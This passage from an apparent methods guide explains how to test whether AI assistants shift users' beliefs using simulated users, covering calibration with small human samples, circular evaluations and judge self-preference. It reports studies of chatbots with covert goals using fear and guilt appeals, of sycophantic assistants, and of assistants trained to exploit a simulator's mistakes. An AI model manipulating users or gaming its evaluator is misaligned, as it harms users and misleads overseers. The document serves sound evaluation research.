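Li and Ji used three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Newer models can predict treatment effects well, at least when asked for the effect directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether language models could forecast the results of economics studies from their published plans. It used only studies whose findings appeared after the model's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's outcomes are; if it is 20 points, 0.053 is about one point. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

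These forecasts come from an outside observer and involve no simulated user or conversation. A tester could still use one as a quick check by describing the planned experiment to a strong model and asking how far nurses will shift. If the forecast is 2 points and the simulated nurses shift by 11, the simulation needs a closer look.

A recent model still made a large error when simulating participants. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play 4,003 Americans from an experiment on climate opinion. The treatment was a message reporting that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. It shifted real participants' beliefs about other people's views by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. This result calls for some caution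 because Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the outcome only after seeing the results, but all five models that answered those questions showed a smaller shift than people did.

### When a match proves little

The same simulation closely matched the human result on a different outcome, the intention to speak up about the climate. The message had almost no effect on this intention in people (0.007 standard deviations) or in Sonnet's simulated participants (0.028). This result passed the test of agreement that Shao and colleagues had set in advance, but a program that always predicted no effect would also have passed.

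To see when this happens, suppose the tester counts a simulation as accurate if its effect is reliably within 5 points of the human one. A program that always predicts zero will pass whenever:

size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < 5

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and 1.645 is the multiplier for the usual 5% test. If real nurses shift by 2 points with a standard error of 1, the shift plus 1.645 standard errors is 3.6, so a simulated nurse who never changes her mind would pass. A tester can do this calculation before running any simulation, and should choose a human experiment with a larger effect if a simulated effect of zero would pass.

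Shao and colleagues applied the same check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from American survey experiments. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81. They were reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect in 58 comparisons, but a forecast of zero would have been as well in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are much better evidence for GPT-4, since a simulator with the same amount of noise and no response to the treatment would have produced only about 1.6 such cases.

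The size of the human study also limits the precision of any check. If nurses' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the study has 100 nurses per condition, the human effect has a standard error of 2.83 points. Even a perfect simulation with a million users can't pass a test of agreement with a margin smaller than about 4.7 points (1.645 × 2.83). A margin of 2 points would require at least 540 nurses per condition.

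### People and their simulated twins

Simulated users do better in some comparisons. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot, without knowing which was which, and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile and a statement of values that the person had written two years earlier. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the four versions in the same overall order as people did, and its estimates of each version's popularity correlated with the human estimates at 0.98. A high correlation is easier to get with so few chatbots, but a developer who only wanted to know which version people liked best would have got the right answer from the simulation.

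The twins were poor substitutes for individual people. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite chatbot 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 40.1% when it read the person's real conversations instead of holding its own. People's own ratings and rankings didn't always agree, but they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first 68.8% of the time.

Much of GPT-4o's error came from the order of the chatbots in its prompt. It chose the first one in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order each time, this bias affected all four chatbots equally, which helps explain why the overall ranking was right even though so many individual judgements were wrong. A tester who always listed the new assistant first would have got a very different result.

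The rankings also measure how much people liked the chatbots, not how much the chatbots changed them. The two most popular versions, which Kirk and colleagues had trained on people's ratings, were also more sycophantic. In real conversations, a flattering or overly agreeable message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more so, but with simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic after a sycophantic message. An evaluation with these simulated users could therefore rank assistants correctly by popularity and still miss a slow escalation between a user and a flattering assistant.

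The replay test by Moore and colleagues measures belief change, so it is closer to what a preference-shift evaluation needs. In that test, simulated users who started from real people's beliefs had an average error of 0.143 to 0.145, compared with 0.151 when one person was used to predict another.

It is encouraging that the simulated users predict a person's outcome about as well as another person does, but this standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because people differ from one another. If outcomes in a group follow a bell curve, always predicting the group's average gives an error about 29% smaller than using the outcome of a randomly chosen member. Here that would be roughly 0.107, well below the simulated users' 0.143. The measure also favours simulated users who are all alike, since a prediction near the average is rarely far wrong, and too little variety is one of the faults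 a tester should look for. The error combines the final belief in the proposition with the final values of the related beliefs and the changes in them, so it doesn't directly measure how well the main shift matched.

### Human data to test against

A tester doesn't always have to recruit people, because some existing experiments could serve as benchmarks. Shen and colleagues released the data from their 1,035 advice chats as the PUPPET dataset, and their paper includes the instructions for all six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful, and two had none. Half of the six adapted their advice to the user's profile.

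To use the dataset, a tester could give each simulated user a participant's profile, question and starting rating, run the chat with the same instructions, and compare the shifts. The versions without a hidden aim can serve as the baseline. Because there was no condition without a chatbot, testers can use the data to measure the added effect of a hidden aim, but not the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. The results may not depend much on which model gives the advice. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash for another 115 people, the average size of a shift was almost identical (15.8 points against 15.7).

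PUPPET also shows why scanning transcripts for manipulation can't replace testing with users. Shen and colleagues scored every chat with prompts from four earlier projects that detect manipulation or rate persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with the size of people's belief shifts, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that predicted the shifts directly did better (0.38 to 0.46), though knowing participants' demographics and personality didn't consistently help them. GPT-4o predicted best (0.54) when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the person's profile, and all four models predicted worst (0.18 to 0.34) when the chatbot used the profile for a helpful aim. A simulator that passes tests on blatant manipulation may therefore do worse on subtler influence.

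The larger Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues compared two chatbots with its information cards. Both chatbots had a covert goal, but only one was told to use manipulative tactics. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of that chatbot's messages contained a tactic such as an appeal to fear, compared with 8.8% of the other's. Yet the two were about equally successful at changing people's views, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Simulated users would fail this benchmark if the chatbot that used more tactics changed their views the most.

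The behavioural results would help test simulated users for the fault that Li and Ji found. In the health and policy tasks, Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often than participants elsewhere but were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Simulated users whose actions follow their beliefs too closely would probably show Indian participants as less likely to act.

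When Akbulut and colleagues generated dialogues with synthetic participants, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people. They think this is probably because synthetic participants behave differently. So even a count of the assistant's tactics can be wrong if the simulated users aren't realistic.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Simulators often do poorly on these checks, but a biased simulator can still be useful if the tester measures the bias and subtracts it. Hullman and Broska call this statistical calibration. They argue that the alternative, testing a simulator in one setting and then trusting it in the next, can't rule out systematic bias, however good the first results looked. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up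 to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

Here is an invented example. A tester runs 2,000 simulated nurses through a conversation with the assistant, and they shift by 10 points on average. The tester also recruits 100 real nurses, who shift by 4. Each of the 100 has a simulated twin with the same profile and starting rating, and the twins shift by 9. The simulator therefore overstates the shift by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is:

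10 + (4 − 9) = 5

The corrected result is 5 points, rather than the 4 measured in people, because the twins of these 100 nurses shifted slightly less than the 2,000 did. This suggests that the tester happened to recruit nurses who are a little harder to influence than average, and the correction adjusts for this.

Its precision depends on how well each twin tracks its own nurse. The correction has two sources of chance error, one for each group:

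standard error = √(s² / 2,000 + d² / 100)

Here s is the standard deviation of the simulated shifts, and d is the standard deviation of the gap between a nurse's shift and her twin's. If real and simulated shifts both have a standard deviation of 20 (it was about 22 in PUPPET), and the correlation between nurses' shifts and their twins' is r, then d² = 2 × 20² × (1 − r). With r = 0.8, d² is 160 and the standard error is √(0.2 + 1.6) = 1.34. The 100 nurses alone would give a standard error of 20/√100 = 2, so adding the simulation reduces it by about a third.

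With r = 0.4, d² is 480 and the standard error is √(0.2 + 4.8) = 2.24. That is worse than ignoring the simulation. The tester can avoid this loss by trusting the twins less, which means starting from the human average and adding only a fraction w of the simulated difference:

4 + w × (10 − 9)

Setting w to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the data from people. When the two standard deviations are equal, the best value of w is r divided by 1.05, where the 0.05 is 100/2,000. For r = 0.4, w is 0.38 and the estimate is about 4.4.

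| Correlation between nurses and twins | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best w | Real nurses needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 256 |
| 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 152 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 118 |
| 0.2 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 104 |

If the simulated twins' results correlate at 0.8 with those of the nurses they are modeled on, a study with 100 people is as informative as one with 256 people and no simulation. At a correlation of 0.4, the 2,000 simulated conversations add only as much information as about 18 more people, and recruiting those people might well be cheaper. Running 200,000 simulated nurses would barely help, because the simulated group already contributes very little of the error.

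The lower half of the table is probably the realistic half. Across all the chats in PUPPET, the best model's predictions correlated with people's shifts at 0.46, and that model had read each person's actual conversation. A twin that holds its own conversation has less information, and in *PRISM-X* such twins were clearly worse at matching their person. A tester could raise the correlation somewhat by running each twin several times and averaging the results to remove some of the randomness in the model's answers, as long as the tester does the same for the 2,000.

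The correction also needs the 100 nurses to be a random sample of the population that the 2,000 personas represent. If the personas describe nurses of every age and the recruits are mostly under 30, the measured bias may be wrong for older nurses. The tester should also choose the prompt before looking at the 100 nurses' results. Otherwise the tester may pick whichever prompt happens to fit those nurses, and the remaining bias will look smaller than it is.

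### One correction for each condition

The corrected 5 points is a shift from the starting rating, so the tester still has to subtract the baseline. The baseline needs correcting too, even if it looks small in simulation. Suppose simulated nurses shift by 1 point after reading a neutral article, while another 100 real nurses who read it shift by 3 points and their simulated twins by 1. The corrected baseline is 1 + (3 − 1) = 3, and the induced shift is 5 − 3 = 2 points. The result would be 4 points without the baseline correction and 9 with neither correction.

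The bias can differ between the conditions because user drift may turn the simulated nurse into a different person in each one, and because some models change their answers after reading about pasta and chess. Correcting both conditions takes twice as many people, and the chance errors in the two corrections combine. Even if the twins' answers correlate with their nurses' at 0.8, the induced shift of 2 points would have a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% margin of about 3.7 points either way, so the tester couldn't rule out that the assistant has no effect.

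A company that has paid for an experiment with 200 nurses would like to reuse the resulting correction for its next assistant. Some evidence suggests that corrections can carry over. Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's predictions for each survey experiment by a factor learned from all the others. This reduced the predictions' squared error from 10% below that of always predicting zero to 66% below it.

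But those predictions were for short survey treatments, and the factor came from dozens of experiments. A correction based on a single assistant has much weaker evidence behind it. Suppose the old assistant argued from facts and the new one plays on guilt. Language models simulating Reddit users were persuaded by purely emotional arguments less often than the real users were, so simulated nurses may shift too little with the new assistant, perhaps by 6 points where real nurses would shift by 12. Subtracting the old 5-point correction would then give an estimated shift of only 1 point, and the more manipulative assistant would be judged harmless.

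When nobody has measured an effect in people, Li and Ji recommend calibrating against experiments with similar interventions or running a small pilot with people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that researchers use simulated averages only after calibrating them on human data and separately testing whether they agree with human responses. A company with human results for five earlier assistants could run a similar test by calculating a correction to its simulated results from four of them and measuring the error on the fifth. If the error is as large as the shifts the company wants to detect, it will need to recruit people again for each new assistant.

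## When the evaluation becomes circular

A company may rely on the simulation alone to avoid recruiting people again for each new assistant. Suppose it uses the same language model for both sides of the conversation. The model was trained on a lot of text that recommends index funds, so it recommends them when it plays the assistant and accepts the advice when it plays the nurse. The simulated nurse's rating rises by 11 points, and it would rise just as much even if real nurses distrusted the advice.

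An evaluation is circular when the system under test and the test share something that determines the result regardless of how real people would respond. A circular result can still be correct, since real nurses might also move by 11 points, but the evaluation gives no reason to believe it. To check for circularity, a tester can suppose that real nurses are twice as stubborn as everyone thought and ask how the evaluation would have shown this.

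The shared element that makes an evaluation circular may be a model that plays both the user and the assistant, a simulator that was also used to train the assistant, an assumption in the persona, or a judge related to the simulator.

### One model on both sides

Experiments that pair related and unrelated models give mixed results. The largest, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), tested 25 customer-service agents built on models from six companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers, and GPT-5.4 played them in a complete rerun. A judge model's ranking of the agents correlated with their ranking by actual success at 0.94 with the Claude customers and 0.93 with the GPT ones. The researchers conclude that the ranking doesn't come from an affinity between related models.

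That conclusion may be premature, because each correlation seems to compare the judge's ranking with success in the same set of conversations. If customers simulated by Claude made the task easier for Claude agents, those agents would succeed more often and the judge would score them higher, so the correlation would stay high. These customers also had assigned goals, such as returning an order, and no beliefs for an agent to change.

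*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested something closer to influence. An assistant watches a simulated person use a phone and proposes tasks, which the person can accept or reject. Three models played the person, and these are the shares of proposals they accepted:

| Simulated user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as assistant | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 34.7% | 32.9% | 23.9% |
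| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The paper reports no same-model bias on the grounds that Claude came first with every simulated user, but Claude could rank first and still score higher when the user is also Claude. Its lead over GPT-5 was 14.8 points when Claude played the user, 9.1 with GPT-5-mini and 3.0 with Qwen. The Qwen assistant came last with the other two users but overtook Gemini when Qwen played the user. These differences are all consistent with same-model bias, but they are weak evidence. The test had only 50 scenarios, the difference between 14.8 and 9.1 could be chance, and the Qwen user accepted at least 74% of proposals from every assistant, which left little room for differences between them.

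Direct measurements of persuasion between models don't show a consistent family effect either. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the estimated effect of Gemini 3.1 on Gemma 4, another Google model, was +0.67, +0.48 and −0.30 in three settings. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini had an effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.6, from an unrelated company, had an effect of +0.34 on Gemma in one setting. Some models seem easy to persuade and others hard, and in these results that matters more than who made the persuader.

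The danger of having a related model play the user is plausible but unproven, and it is easy to avoid, because a tester can use another company's model instead. Realism scores may not reveal favouritism. Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing sets of measures detected it. The researchers' own measure did, by comparing the agents' ranking with one based on real users' reactions. However, it barely distinguished biased from unbiased groups when only a tenth of the replayed conversations were biased.

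### Training against the simulated user

A developer who has built a simulated user to measure preference shifts can also use it to train the assistant to avoid causing them. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes.

Carroll and colleagues checked for this with their recommenders. They trained some on the ground-truth users, whose equations they had written, and others on a transformer that had learned to imitate those users from clicks. They then scored every recommender twice, once with the transformer and once with the ground-truth equations. Each score adds up the value of the chosen items according to users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random feed.

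| Recommender | Trained on | Score from the transformer | Score from the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ground-truth users | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| No penalty | Transformer | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalty for shifts | Ground-truth users | 14.87 | 16.05 |
| Penalty for shifts | Transformer | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The unpenalised recommender trained on the transformer scores 7.17 under the transformer but only 3.36 under the ground truth, an excess of 3.8 points. The transformer also overestimates the score of the unpenalised recommender that never trained on it, by 2.6 points, which leaves about 1.2 points attributable to training. Most of the error comes from the simulator's inaccuracy on feeds that push users a long way.

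For the recommender with 7.17, the transformer estimated engagement almost perfectly (6.49 against a true 6.40). Nearly all of its error came from valuing the items by the preferences users would have had under a random feed, where it gave 1.48 instead of −1.83. A company that checked engagement against real clicks could therefore find the simulator excellent. But the simulator would still understate the distance from the random-feed baseline (5.0 instead of 8.2), which is the number a preference-shift evaluation needs.

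The penalised recommenders score far above the unpenalised ones on either measure, so the transformer simulator is good enough to distinguish a harmful system from a much safer one. It is less reliable when two systems are close, scoring the penalised recommender that trained on it slightly above the other penalised one, while the ground-truth ranking is the reverse. The difference is small, but circularity would produce this kind of error. Since the ground-truth users are simulated too, this experiment can't show how large the problem would be with people.

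In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used both language-model judges and people to evaluate assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, including a language model instructed to role-play a user and a simulator trained on real users' messages. The judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100, and 283 people later compared the assistants on writing tasks.

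| Test | Original assistant | Trained with role-played users | Trained with users learned from real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with a new simulated user, kept out of training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People's preference over the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-played user. When tested with the new simulated user, which learned from a separate set of real conversations, they differ by almost 10 points. But even in this test, the assistant trained with role-play scores 12 points higher than the original, although people noticed no gain.

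Some of the remaining illusory improvement may come from the judges, since the models that scored these conversations also supplied the reward during training. With other judges and a benchmark of real users' tasks, the role-play-trained assistant beat the original only 55.4% of the time. Changing the simulator but not the judge may therefore leave the evaluation partly circular. The study measured helpfulness, not persuasion, but an assistant trained not to change a simulated nurse's preferences could fail in the same way, by learning which attempts at influence that particular simulated nurse ignores.

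An agent's advantage with the simulated user it trained with doesn't always last. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a smaller simulated user and another with a larger one. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern had disappeared and all the differences were within the noise.

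Much research on persuasion has no second simulator that could reveal the circularity. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used one small Llama model as the listener in all its experiments, both to measure persuaders and to train them. Strictly speaking, its finding that larger models persuade better applies only to persuading that Llama model.

### An assumption that comes back as a finding

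*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) had language models try to persuade simulated people with five personas, including a gullible one, an anxious one and a resilient one. The resilient persona was the hardest to persuade, and the paper presents this as evidence that resilience protects people against unethical persuasion. But a model told to play a resilient person will resist if it follows its instructions, so the result only confirms that the prompt worked. That is worth checking, but it isn't evidence about resilient people.

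The assumption can be harder to spot in a more elaborate simulator, such as the one by Moore and colleagues, whose Bayesian-network users each respond to only one style of argument. In the researchers' data from people, emotional language had no detectable relation to how far people moved, although a separate analysis found more of it in the conversations of people who moved a lot. The simulator also can't reproduce people's negative response to a persuader that stresses its own credibility, because in it an appeal to authority can strengthen an argument or have no effect, but never weaken it.

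The researchers don't claim to have discovered that emotional appeals work, but a tester who borrowed their simulator could easily make that claim by accident. An assistant that plays on guilt would do well with every user set to respond to emotion, and one that boasts about its expertise would never put off a simulated user.

The remedy is to take such settings from people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) does this with records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. It used the real verdicts from 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases in all, to estimate how the court weighed evidence in each session. It then put those estimates into the simulation, so facts about people can now change the result. But a setting fitted to some verdicts has to predict others before it counts as knowledge, and how a court weighed evidence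 of theft may be a poor guide to how a nurse weighs advice on shares.

### A relative of the simulator judges its realism

Moore and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to rate how human-like a person or simulated user seemed, given the conversation and the belief ratings. Their Bayesian-network user scored 81.3 out of 100, real people scored 80.0, and the two prompted users scored about 64. The Bayesian-network user's replies were written by GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the judge.

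A judge that gives real people a score of 80 is measuring how well a user fits its own criteria for seeming human, and a simulated user can fit those criteria as well as real people do. The simulated user's 17-point advantage over the prompted users almost disappeared in the replay test, which compared users with what people had actually come to believe.

Favouritism towards the judge's own model family may not be the reason. If the prompted users also ran on GPT-5.4-mini, there was no difference in model family for the judge to favour. Other work does suggest that judges favour models from their own family. Bodhwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave agents higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and that the gap was 0.75 points larger, on a 7-point scale, when the agent was also a Claude model. They call this self-preference, though the numbers would look the same if GPT-5.5 scored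 Claude models too low.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using one model's judgment to justify another model's output is circular, however good the judge becomes, because the judgment is just another output of the same kind. This goes too far, because in the customer-service tests the judgments clearly carried information. Four judges from two companies ranked the agents much as a largely automatic check of the results did, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. But we know this only because there was a check to compare them with. The judges were much less reliable in close contests, and averaging all four produced 27 errors in 87 pairs, the same number as the best single judge.

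A better design gives the judge a task with a known correct answer. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the judge is given a real user's reply and a simulated one, in random order, and rates which of them the real user wrote. A tester can then check whether the judge can tell real replies from simulated ones at all.

### How far the usual replies reach

Researchers who work with simulations can answer that every model's conclusions follow from its assumptions. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand assumes the strength of steel, and nobody calls the calculation circular. Likewise, the researchers claim only that if users update their beliefs in a certain way, a certain assistant will move them by a certain amount. That claim can be true whatever real people are like, and it can be surprising. In the vaccine model, for example, a bot limited to true facts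 misled a forewarned user more than one that makes things up, although nobody had written that result into the model.

This is a good defence when the same assumptions could have produced a different result. Carroll and colleagues' penalty might have failed on their own artificial users, so its success is informative. The resilient persona could hardly have been the easiest to persuade, so finding that it wasn't is less informative.

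The defence is weaker for a prompted simulated user, because nobody can state the assumption except as "nurses respond as this version of this model does under this prompt", which no one has a reason to accept. The problem becomes clear when simulators disagree. Among Moore and colleagues' six persuaders, the program that only repeats the proposition came first, second or last, depending on which of the three simulated users it talked to. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian-network user than with the others.

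Each of the three rankings is correct if its assumptions hold, but a company deciding what to release needs to know which assumptions do hold. The most believable result is that bare repetition ranks last, but it can't count as evidence for the Bayesian-network user that produced it, because that user's formula gives bare assertions little weight.

The other reply is that models can play the user, the assistant and the judge, provided that independent human data enters somewhere and could contradict them. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 real conversations between people and assistants, which testers can use to check simulated users' ratings of the same assistants. Simulators with detailed user profiles agreed with people 26% better than simulators with plain prompts, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Correcting a simulation with a small human sample works on the same principle.

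Human data removes the circularity only from the step where it is used, and it has to measure the right thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations. A judge model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.85, which most developers would accept as validation. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that people found satisfying had failed at the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The judge predicted satisfaction, which was unrelated to success. A preference-shift evaluation checked against users' satisfaction would have the same flaw.

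The data also has to be independent. Zhou and colleagues used real users' reactions as their reference ranking, but the same Claude model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so any systematic labelling error could affect both.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The easiest check is to repeat the evaluation with a second simulated user built on an unrelated model. If the assistant moves one simulated nurse by 11 points and the other by 2, at least one simulation is inaccurate. Two results of 11 points would be weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

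In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much of their error models share. Six models from four families answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Comparing the models with one another could not reveal this shared part. About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between two countries. Similarly, comparing the assistant with the baseline would cancel any error that is the same in both conditions, but user drift can make the error differ between them.

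Disagreement between the models was still useful for deciding what to check with people. Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of the country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the rest that had a clear verdict, the share that were off by more than ten percentage points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to recruit people, but errors remained too common for agreement to justify leaving people out. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports an example from conversations rather than surveys, in which two simulated customers gave the same agent an identical score of 0.947, although one scored 0.474 for fidelity as a user and the other 0.737.

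A developer who trains an assistant on simulated users should reserve a separate simulated user for testing, ideally one trained on different human data, and pair it with a different judge. The developer should run this test only once, at the end. Checking the scores every week and keeping the versions that do best makes the test part of the training. Suh and colleagues' results suggest treating any gain that remains on this test as an overestimate, since a 12-point gain remained on theirs and people didn't notice it.

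The tester should also run an assistant known to have little effect on real people. One that chats about an unrelated topic is a good choice, since such chats hardly changed people's beliefs in the conspiracy experiment. If the simulated nurse's view of investing moves by 8 points after a chat about cats, the tester needs to fix the simulation before using it to judge any assistant.
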